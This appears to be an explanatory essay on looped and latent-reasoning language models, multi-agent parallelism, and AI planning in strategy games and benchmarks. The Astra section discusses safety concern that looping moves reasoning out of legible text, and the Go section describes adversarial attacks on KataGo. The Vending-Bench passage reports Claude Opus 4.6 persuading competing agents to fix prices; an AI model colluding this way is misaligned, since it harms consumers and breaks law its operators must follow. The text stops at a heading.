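The chain of dependent steps is as long as in a model with 44 different blocks, but the model stores only half as many block weights. Raschka explains that the two runs still take about as much computation as 44 separate blocks would. They also take as much working memory, because each block produces different numbers on the second run and the model has to keep both sets. The developers tried sharing this memory between the runs, which halved it, but the model performed worse.

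Models often fail two-hop questions when they answer immediately. A second run through the layers should help, because it lets the lower layers use a fact found in the upper ones without the model having to write it down.

### How many loops help

Two runs were the best compromise for Nanbeige. Further runs added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Other looped models use more.

The best-known research model is Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Huginn has two opening blocks, four that repeat in a loop, and two closing blocks. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 block operations.

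*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Ouro models, which repeat their whole stack of layers and were trained with at most four loops. The table gives percentage scores for Huginn on school science questions, and for two versions of Ouro on a broad exam and a set of olympiad problems.

| Loops | Huginn, science questions | Ouro 1.4B, broad exam | Ouro 2.6B Thinking, olympiad problems |
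|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 41.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | – | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| 3 | – | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| 6 | – | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 64.5 | 39.3 |
| 16 | 68.4 | – | – |
| 32 | 69.9 | – | – |

The first few loops help most in all three columns. After that, the result depends heavily on training. Huginn keeps improving slowly, while Ouro gets worse beyond the four loops it trained with. The version that writes long solutions loses about half its score by the eighth loop. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the same pattern in small models trained with exactly two loops. One such model had a prediction error of 5.01 with one loop, 2.93 with two, 3.03 with three and 3.53 with six.

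Harder tasks can use more loops. When Huginn answered difficult science questions with no solved examples to read, its score levelled off after 8 to 12 loops. With 25 to 50 examples, its score kept improving up to about 32 loops. Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop looping once its next-token prediction had almost stopped changing. It then used about 3.5 more loops on average for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

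Looping helps a model use what it knows but doesn't add to its knowledge. Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of information per weight, but looped models are much better at combining facts. The gain is smaller when both kinds of model use the same amount of computation. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that matched looped and ordinary models for computation per token, number of weights and working memory. It estimated that the looped models needed 7 to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

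*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop also delays the next token by another full pass through the repeated blocks. So far, loops have lengthened the chain of computation for each token by a modest factor, whereas a model can write thousands of tokens.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Looping attracted much wider attention in early September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

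This fits a stack of layers that runs twice, but also a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka thinks Astra highly likely uses some looping, though he notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design. He attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

Pachocki's figure does limit how much hidden serial reasoning Astra can do. If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, it can perform at most twice as many dependent steps per token. But Astra still writes out its reasoning, and each written token adds another pass through the model, so on a hard problem nearly all of its available depth comes from the text.

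Kahn describes looping as taking part of the chain of thought out of natural language. Raschka objects that ordinary layers also compute without writing anything, and that reusing them does not suppress the text. Some of the safety researchers Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might loop far more.

### Whether the hidden states settle

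If a network repeatedly applies the same operation to its own output, the output may settle or keep changing. For example, suppose each loop halves a number and adds 3. Starting from 0, the results are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. Starting from 20, they are 13, 9.5, 7.75 and so on, also approaching 6. Six is a fixed point because halving 6 and adding 3 gives 6 again, and it is an attractor because other starting numbers lead to it. If each loop adds 3 without halving, the number grows forever.

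Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for fixed points in four looped language models. They ran each model for 128 loops on school mathematics problems and measured after each loop how far its internal numbers were from their final values. Huginn, Parcae and a converted version of Meta's Llama settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

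In the models that settle, each layer in the loop has its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle on every pass. It changes from one layer to the next but returns to the same value at the end of each loop. A Hopfield network at rest, by contrast, doesn't change at all.

Geiping and colleagues had found that Huginn's state did not settle for some tokens. For some, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, it circled in an orbit. For others, it moved steadily in one direction, which could be used to count loops. These cases are rare. Blayney and colleagues found that about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle, or 0.14% with the long opening instructions that Geiping and colleagues had used. These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney's team chose by eye.

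Whether a model settles depends partly on its design. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama feed the original text back in at the start of every loop, much as the calculation above adds 3 each time. Ouro does not. The factor that corresponds to halving also matters. It is 0.48 in the converted Llama, although this describes only the simplest part of what the loop does. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which they could set the factor directly. With a factor of 0.25, the models' predictions stayed steady well beyond the 16 loops used in training, while a factor of 1 made their predictions worse.

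Huginn's fixed points are true attractors, because the model reaches similar states from different random starting points. But they are a poor match for the settled thoughts in Rumelhart's and Herd's theories, where the whole network settles on a single candidate. Huginn has a separate state for each token, and each state settles separately. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that these states settle after different numbers of loops, and that a later token's state can settle before an earlier one's. A sentence of thirty tokens therefore has thirty states settling at overlapping times.

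It is also unclear whether successive loops form a train of thought. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether the intermediate results of arithmetic problems appeared inside Huginn in order from loop to loop. They found little evidence of this, although their method could have missed some. Huginn also solved many more school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps than when it relied on loops alone. In the models Blayney and colleagues studied, each loop tends to repeat the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, from its first layer to its last, so a loop is more like rereading the same text than taking the next step in an argument. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a review of this research, describes the evidence for a literal hidden chain of thought as mixed.

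Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether settling helps a model reason or restricts it.

### A network modelled on the brain

Small networks built for puzzles offer a more direct test, because their designers deliberately built in features of human thought. In 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million weights, about a hundredth as many as Nanbeige. Some brain regions work at slower rhythms than others, so the designers gave the network a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. The fast module runs for several steps until it nears a stable state. The slow module then updates once, and the fast module starts working toward a new stable state.

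The model did remarkably well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Looped Actor* (2026) notes that this model and a simpler successor outperformed leading reasoning models there with less than 0.01% as many weights. (Large models have caught up since. Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the series.)

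In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, investigated which parts of the model were responsible for its performance. The model scored 32% on the hidden puzzles of the first version of ARC-AGI. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score on the public puzzles by only about five percentage points. An outer loop, which the original paper discussed much less, made a larger difference. In this loop, the whole model revises its previous result, and the first revision added 13 points. Much of the remaining performance came from training on the solved examples that accompany the test puzzles.

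Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then dropped the two modules. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes her Tiny Recursive Model as a single small network that repeatedly improves a hidden state and its current answer. The model solved 84.8% of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55.0% for the original.

The division of labour that the designers took from the brain therefore contributed little, while repeated revision contributed a lot. But a network that keeps revising one current answer still considers one candidate at a time, so these results leave open whether reasoning must work that way.

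### Settling on many answers at once

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained networks of this family to have attractors that each represent a complete solution. To solve a Sudoku, their network holds a state for the whole grid and repeatedly updates all of it, rather than filling in one cell at a time. They measure how settled the state is by how much one more update would change it, ‖f(z; x) − z‖, where x is the puzzle, z is the current state and f is the update. This residual is zero at a fixed point.

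The researchers trained the network so that the states it settled into would be correct solutions. They started it from random states and added noise to its updates so that it would learn to reach the solution from many different states. Although training used at most 16 updates, the trained network kept improving for more than 1,000, equivalent to a network of over 40,000 layers. Easy puzzles needed only one to five updates.

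| Network | Hard Sudoku solved | Hard mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 64 different layers, no repetition | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% | 0.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Depth only partly explains the 64-layer network's failure. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap largely to generalisation, because a network that reuses one operation can't memorise a separate procedure for each layer.

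Their best results came from letting many copies settle at the same time. Each copy starts from a different random state and runs independently. If a single start leads to the right solution 30% of the time, at least one of ten will find it about 97% of the time. The program then selects an answer according to how well the copies have settled, because in a well-trained network the most settled state is usually correct.

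Extra starts helped little until each copy had made about four updates, the equivalent of 168 layers, because copies that have barely begun to settle don't include a good answer to select. These puzzles therefore need serial steps before parallel candidates help, which is close to what Liu and colleagues would predict. The network relies on attractors as heavily as any theory of the cortex does, but it doesn't need to finish one candidate before starting the next.

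The network can also settle on a wrong answer. If training has left a stable state that doesn't solve the puzzle, a network that reaches it will stay there however many more updates it runs. Trying more starting points can help if there is also a stable state that does solve the puzzle. If there isn't, neither more updates nor more starting points will help.

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) describes related networks that loop until their state has almost stopped changing. Unlike an ordinary forward pass, these networks can vary how much they compute, so they might handle a price war that could last three months or thirty. Sudoku and mazes, though, have one right answer and no opponent. A firm facing a rival may have no plan that satisfies every constraint, and a network could settle on a plan that is merely familiar.

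### 1,023 steps or ten layers

Written reasoning is also sequential, because a model writes one token at a time. Whether this is a disadvantage depends on the structure of the problem.

Suppose a model has to add 1,024 numbers. A running total takes 1,023 additions, one after another. Adding in pairs, as the clerks did with eight numbers, also takes 1,023 additions, but in only ten layers.

Xu and Sato (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They represent a calculation as a network of operations, each of which can run only after the operations that feed it. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it. A model that writes out one result after another can carry out any such calculation in a number of steps proportional to the network's size. A looped transformer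 can do it in a number of loops proportional to the depth, because each loop computes a whole layer. For the 1,024 numbers, the difference is roughly a hundredfold.

The result also fits the complexity classes that Liu and colleagues use. With about (log n)^k loops, a looped transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while a model that writes the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). If those classes differ, as most researchers believe, the looped model can solve some problems that the writing model can't solve in the same number of steps.

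Xu and Sato then trained small models on four tasks in which much of the work can be done in parallel. The table shows how many loops or written steps the models needed for a high score.

| Task | Looped model | Model that writes steps |
|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements in order | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 steps |
| Deciding whether a route exists in a network | 99.0% with 6 loops | 100% with 64 steps |
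| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Counting the edits that turn one string into another | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

But a model that adds 512 pairs at once needs room to store 512 results. In the proof, the looped model's weights grow with the size of the whole calculation, while the writing model can stay small and store its results in the text it writes. Each loop also takes more arithmetic than a written step, because it recomputes the numbers for the entire text. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is still comparable, because modern processors handle such bulk work well.

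If each step depends on the one before, as in a price war where each firm sets its price in response to its rival's last price, size and depth are the same and loops save nothing.

Written reasoning also has the advantage of randomness. A model picks each written token partly at random, so it can simulate a random process, write down the outcome and try again. Xu and Sato define the hidden steps between tokens as deterministic. They prove that, if randomness makes certain counting problems easier, a writing model can estimate some quantities by sampling that a looped model cannot estimate with any reasonable number of loops. A planner who wants to know how often a strategy survives across a huge number of possible markets has a problem of this general kind. Designers can add randomness in other ways, though, as Huang and colleagues do with random starting states.

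### Filling in the page out of order

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several tokens at each step, anywhere in the answer, instead of producing text one token at a time. If reasoning didn't need any particular order, these models should be able to complete a long argument in a few steps.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Reasoning*, found that diffusion language models can fill in text out of order only when the problem is easy. Given x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model may fill in the formula and the solution x = −1 almost at once, then complete the working in between. On problems whose answers it can't produce directly, it fills in the text more or less from beginning to end. For answers of about 80 tokens, accuracy fell by more than 10% when the model had 64 steps instead of at least one per token, and by about 40% when it had 32.

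The models were small and from 2025, and later versions may do better, but the pattern is what we would expect if the difficulty lies in the problem. A model can't reliably fill in the fifth line of a calculation before it has produced the fourth. This supports the view that some steps must depend on earlier ones. It doesn't show whether each step must contain a single candidate, since one line of text could list three plans.

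### Thoughts that hold several options

When a language model writes a token, it has to choose just one, even if it gives one word a probability of 40% and another 35%. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta developed a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", that lets a model skip this choice. The model instead passes its final hidden state, a list of numbers, directly to the next forward pass as input.

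Such a list can represent a mixture. Suppose a traveller at A can go to B or C. B leads only to D, which is a dead end, and C leads to E, which leads to the destination, F. A model that writes its reasoning might try B and D, go back, and then try C, E and F, which takes five steps. A continuous thought can represent B and C together. If B is (1, 0) and C is (0, 1), the list (0.5, 0.5) means "B or C". The second thought represents D and E, and the third includes F, so the model needs three steps and doesn't have to go back.

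Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a transformer with two layers can search a network of places in this way. It needs at most as many continuous thoughts as there are links on the shortest route between the two places farthest apart. The best method then known for a shallow transformer that writes ordinary tokens needed a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of places. As Xu and Sato put it, continuous thoughts let a model explore several lines of reasoning at once.

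In the original experiments by Hao and colleagues, the Coconut model got 97.0% right on a logic task that required searching among many connected statements, against 77.5% for a model that wrote its steps. Coconut did worse on school mathematics problems, getting 34.1% right against 42.9%. Mixtures seem to help when the difficulty is choosing among branches, and much less when each step requires an exact calculation.

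Detailed plans also bring back the binding problem, which Herd and colleagues give as a reason for considering plans in turn. A model can easily mix several places in one thought, because it needs to know only that B and C are both reachable. A mixture of detailed plans is harder to use unless the model can tell which features belong to which plan. A longer list of numbers makes it easier to keep these combinations separate, but the proofs for route-finding don't show how many detailed plans a model could hold without confusing them.

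Even so, a continuous thought of this kind is far from settled, and it is useful because it leaves the model's choice open.

### Many agents and Amdahl's law

The simplest alternative to a single train of thought is to run many at once. A company can start hundreds of copies of a model, give each a different part of a problem or a different plan to examine, and have another copy compare what they find.

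A rule that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 limits how much time this saves. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If a tenth of the work is serial and 950 agents share the rest, the speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/950), or about 9.9. Even an unlimited number of agents couldn't raise it above 10, because the serial tenth would still take as long as before.

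| Share of work that is serial | Speed-up with 10 agents | With 100 agents | With 950 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 487 |

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude models had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a common gene-editing tool. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered this essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic had said that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts.

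A database search suits this arrangement, since an agent can examine one stretch of DNA without waiting for the results from another. The serial part is deciding what to look for, comparing the candidates and following up the best. If the serial part made up a tenth of the work, one agent could have done the whole job in about nine days, but if it made up a thousandth, one agent would have needed about 14 months. It is therefore hard to tell from the team's size alone how much time it saved.

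Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. People with more agents often attempt a bigger job, such as searching ten databases instead of one, and most of the additional work can run in parallel. The law also leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, which reduces the speedup. A team of 950 agents has about 450,000 pairs, so if every agent had to consult every other, the team would spend most of its time on messages.

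A planner made of many software agents could examine hundreds of market-entry plans at once, even if each agent considered only one. Defenders of the human organisation can point out that companies and armies also divide their work, that every person in them still thinks one thought at a time, and that each of the 950 agents may have done the same. That describes the parts fairly, but the question is what the whole system needs to make good decisions. With software, it is also hard to say where one thinker ends and another begins, because all the agents can run on the same weights, and a designer can merge their findings after every step or let them work alone for hours.

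Some delays come from outside the planner. If a rival takes a week to respond to each price change, the small firm can make about 52 moves a year, however many agents work on each move.

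## Whether non-human methods work in unfamiliar, open-ended situations

The small firm also has very little to learn from in fifty-two moves a year, and even those may mislead it if the rival hires a new manager. Defenders of human-style deliberation think people have their greatest advantage in such situations, where past experience is not enough and nobody can write down the rules.

### Theories that run ahead of the data

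The management scholars Felin and Holweg developed this claim at length in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories that go beyond the data and then look for evidence or create it. They call a mismatch between what someone believes and what the current evidence supports a "data-belief asymmetry". Psychologists usually treat such a mismatch as a bias, but Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on it, because somebody has to act on an idea before there is evidence for it.

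Their main example is powered flight. In 1888, Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that a machine carrying a person could not fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in the idea. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Anyone who based their beliefs on this record would have given up on building a flying machine.

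The Wright brothers asked why the earlier attempts had failed. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at the weight of birds, but the brothers studied how birds hold their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel, tested wings of various shapes at various angles, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift. They used their theory to decide what to measure, and so collected data that nobody else had.

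Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, when the Church tried Galileo. They argue that it would have labeled his view of the heavens delusional, because its output would depend on how often a claim appeared in its training text. For similar reasons, they doubt that such models can make good strategic decisions. A firm gains an advantage by seeing something its rivals don't, and firms that consult the same prediction machine will get similar advice.

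### What the argument rules out

The imaginary model of 1633 had no telescope. Galileo had used one to see Venus go through a full set of phases, like the moon's, which could not happen in Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. A scholar with the same library as the model and no telescope might also have sided with Ptolemy. The thought experiment therefore combines two limits, learning only from text and being unable to make new observations. A machine that can run experiments does not have the second limit.

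A model trained to predict text also need not repeat the most common opinion. DeepSeek V3 could solve equations it had probably never seen, because doing the calculation is often the best way to predict the answer. Developers can also train a model further by rewarding correct answers, regardless of what most people have written. AlphaZero learned without any human games, so conventional opinion about chess couldn't limit it. Its search also tries some moves that look worse on current evidence, in order to get more evidence.

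Someone can also test a long shot without believing in it. Suppose a $1,000 wind-tunnel experiment would settle whether a design can fly, and the design is worth $1 million if it can. Someone who gives the design a 1% chance should expect the experiment to bring in $10,000 on average, ten times its cost. Felin and Holweg are probably right that a careful reader of the evidence in 1900 would have thought flight unlikely, but that reader could still have paid for the experiment on these grounds.

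Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose an example in which the unlikely belief turned out to be true, and that it is hard to tell a mistaken belief from one that is ahead of its time. Lilienthal also believed in flight, and many inventors have ignored good evidence and been wrong. The Wright brothers stood out less for their belief than for how well they tested their ideas, and nothing in the argument shows that a machine could not do the same.

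The argument is therefore a good objection to systems that learn only from a fixed body of text, but not to machines in general. It also gives little reason to think a machine must organise its reasoning as humans do, because a system could form fifty theories and test them all together. In a footnote, Felin and Holweg accept that future AI systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe. They also mention the original ARC-AGI puzzles, by the AI researcher François Chollet, as a way to check whether a system can solve problems it hasn't seen before. Later puzzles in that series now provide some of the best evidence against their view.

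### A weak player that beats superhuman programs

Experiments with the board game Go support the worry more than the history of flight does. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a neural network with search, much as AlphaZero does.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker.

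The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than any human. The attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo examined a million positions per move and 72% when it examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

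The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had already begun adding examples of the trick to its training. The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds, and separately replaced the usual kind of network with a transformer. The first two repaired programs did well against attacks they had trained on, and the transformer did well against the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against all three.

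| Repair | Positions the defender examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Examples in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

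Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, but the first in the table tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no good reason. The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker in the fourth row won 81% of the games reported there, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move.

A person who has seen the ring once can recognise a larger or differently shaped one, but KataGo had trouble doing so even after many examples. The transformer failed too, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter positions that neither side would choose to create.

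This is a weakness of amortised computation. Search doesn't fully correct it, because the network that misjudges the ring also guides which moves the search explores. But the results are weaker evidence that strategic thinking requires a mind organised like a human's. KataGo's weights stay fixed during a match, while a person who loses to a trick can learn from it before the next game. KataGo seems to lack the ability to learn quickly from a few examples, which doesn't require considering plans one at a time.

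The attacker, also a program, found this weakness by trial and error, using a strategy that any Go teacher would have called hopeless. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of its human users had found the weakness. Neither program wrote out any reasoning. In this case, then, one non-human method failed against an unfamiliar tactic that another had discovered.

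### Planning among people who talk

In the board game Diplomacy, unlike in Go, players can make promises, and nothing forces them to keep their word. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, negotiating in private before each turn and then revealing their moves simultaneously. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, a program that Meta entered in an online league in 2022.

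Self-play alone works badly in this game. A program that learns only from copies of itself may develop habits that human allies don't understand or won't accept. An earlier self-play program from the same group was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but played poorly among several people. Cicero therefore combined planning with a model of how people behave:

1. A network trained on human games estimated what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far.
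2. A planning algorithm adjusted those estimates on the assumption that players also want to do well.
3. Cicero chose the action with the best expected result against the predicted actions.
4. A language model wrote a message to fit Cicero's planned action and the action it wanted from the other player.
5. Filters removed many messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

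Cicero repeated the planning whenever it sent or received a message. The second step gives each action a probability proportional to

τ × e^(Q/λ),

where τ is the probability from the model of human behaviour, Q is the action's expected value to that player, and λ determines how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose the conversation suggests that an ally is 80% likely to keep a promise and 20% likely to break it, and that breaking it would earn the ally one extra point. With λ = 10, the predicted chance of betrayal is about 22%. With λ = 1 it is 40%, and with λ = 0.25 it is 93%. (The full algorithm repeats this calculation, because the value of each action depends on what the others do.)

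Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games against 82 people, who averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. No player sent a message during the games suggesting they thought Cicero was a program.

Cicero used language to talk to other players, but it planned by using probabilities to calculate lists of moves. It is therefore good evidence that a system can handle promises and suspicion without human-like written steps. But the rules were fixed and Cicero had learned from more than 125,000 human games, so the situation was hardly new to it. It also considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how the message might change a relationship later in the game.

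Later programs needed less specialised machinery. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a general language model on just 100 games of Diplomacy without negotiation. The model beat DipNet, an earlier Diplomacy program, when both were trained on the same games, and it did so without search. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had ordinary language models play the full game, including the negotiation, with no special training. Larger models did best, but even a fairly small one with 24 billion weights could reliably complete a game. These models apply general knowledge from their training text to a game they have rarely or never played, which Cicero couldn't do.

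### Plans that models write and then forget

Longer games are harder for language models. In Civilization VI, a computer game that can last 300 turns or more, each player builds an empire and can win in six ways, such as by conquest or scientific progress. In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), models from four families played 23 full games against the game's built-in opponents and won three.

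The models wrote their plans in a diary, in ordinary language, and then often failed to carry them out. They fulfilled 48% to 66% of their stated commitments within ten turns, with partial success counted as half. They were also advised to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats they could have seen coming, they had not checked during the last 20 turns.

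Part of the problem is that these models saw only what they asked for, whereas a person playing the game notices a great deal on the screen without trying. The follow-through score also penalises a model that drops a plan for a good reason. The study is small and has no human players for comparison. Even so, the models played poorly despite their human-like written reasoning, so written reasoning isn't sufficient for good long-term strategy.

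Models also have trouble judging investments whose benefits come late. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) tested five leading models on Freeciv, a game of the same type, by showing them pairs of positions and asking which would lead to the better outcome. In every pair, the position with the higher current score was worse in the long run. The models chose correctly in only 26% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance. They seem to have relied on the current score.

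Organising the system differently can reduce such problems. *SAGA* (2026) divides the planning for a Civilization-style game among six specialist controllers, for areas such as diplomacy, city development and war. Each controller has its own plan, so an emergency in one area doesn't push aside long-term plans in the others. The system had a higher average score than five other language-model systems, and clearly beat all five on city development, a long-term investment that they tended to sacrifice. Each controller works with text, but the system runs six plans side by side, which is more like how a government works than how one person thinks.

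Simulated businesses are closer to the small firm's situation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers, bargaining with them by email and setting prices. Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons in text, finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which also reasons in text, finished with about $8,000 three months later. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to agree on prices, which avoided a price war but would be illegal in many real markets.

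### Games without instructions

The strongest evidence about new situations comes from ARC-AGI-3, the current test in the series Chollet began. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it in as few actions as possible. The games used for scoring are not public. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them.

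In spring 2026, leading language models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, according to Raschka. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also learned efficiently. On 96% of levels, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the typical person who completed the level. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

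Astra built theories much as Felin and Holweg say people do. It kept notes on where objects were, what rules they seemed to follow and what it planned to do next. In one setup, it could also write programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote four separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. A system that guesses at hidden rules, acts on its guesses and checks the results does more than repeat its training data.

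Astra's score depended heavily on how much of its earlier work it could keep.

| Reasoning setting | Keeps only the notes it chooses to write | Keeps its reasoning and earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 96.7% in the first row doesn't show that Astra could do without written reasoning. At that setting, it still played each game one action at a time and saw each result before choosing the next action, so the record of play could serve as a long chain of steps. OpenAI doesn't let ARC Prize see the reasoning that Astra keeps, so outsiders can't tell what form it takes. At the other settings, Astra reasons in text before it acts.

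The notes were also only partly human-like. One read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a shorthand that Astra invented for moving coloured mechanisms. A person might write something similar after enough practice. Astra's success therefore supports the view that hard problems need many dependent steps, but it is weak evidence about whether each step must contain a single settled thought.

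Not all language models have this ability either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI test but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. A smaller model can sometimes do better with a different method. In ARC Prize (2026), a small language model won a midyear competition for open-source entries. It treated each game as a programming problem, writing and running code between moves.

ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and respond the same way every time. A developer can also train a model on the public games and similar ones, so the games used for scoring may be more familiar to the model than to a person who has never seen any. The patrols in the maze follow a pattern, unlike a rival that studies the player and changes its plan.

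### Work that clients would pay for

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI systems on less tidy problems. Its 240 real freelance projects come from areas such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis, and took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI system receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

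The best system in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%.

An apartment plan or an animated advertisement has no single right answer, and a designer can't list the possible moves as in chess. This makes progress on such projects harder to explain by stored answers or by search using known rules. Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional standard on more than half the projects. The client also sets the goal, and nobody is trying to make the project fail.

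These systems reason in text and use ordinary software, so they have human-like written steps. Their success is therefore poor evidence that search and amortised computation are enough by themselves. It fits both the view that long chains of steps are necessary and the view that capable systems come to resemble people. Evaluators see only the finished work, so we can't use the index to decide between these views.

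### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

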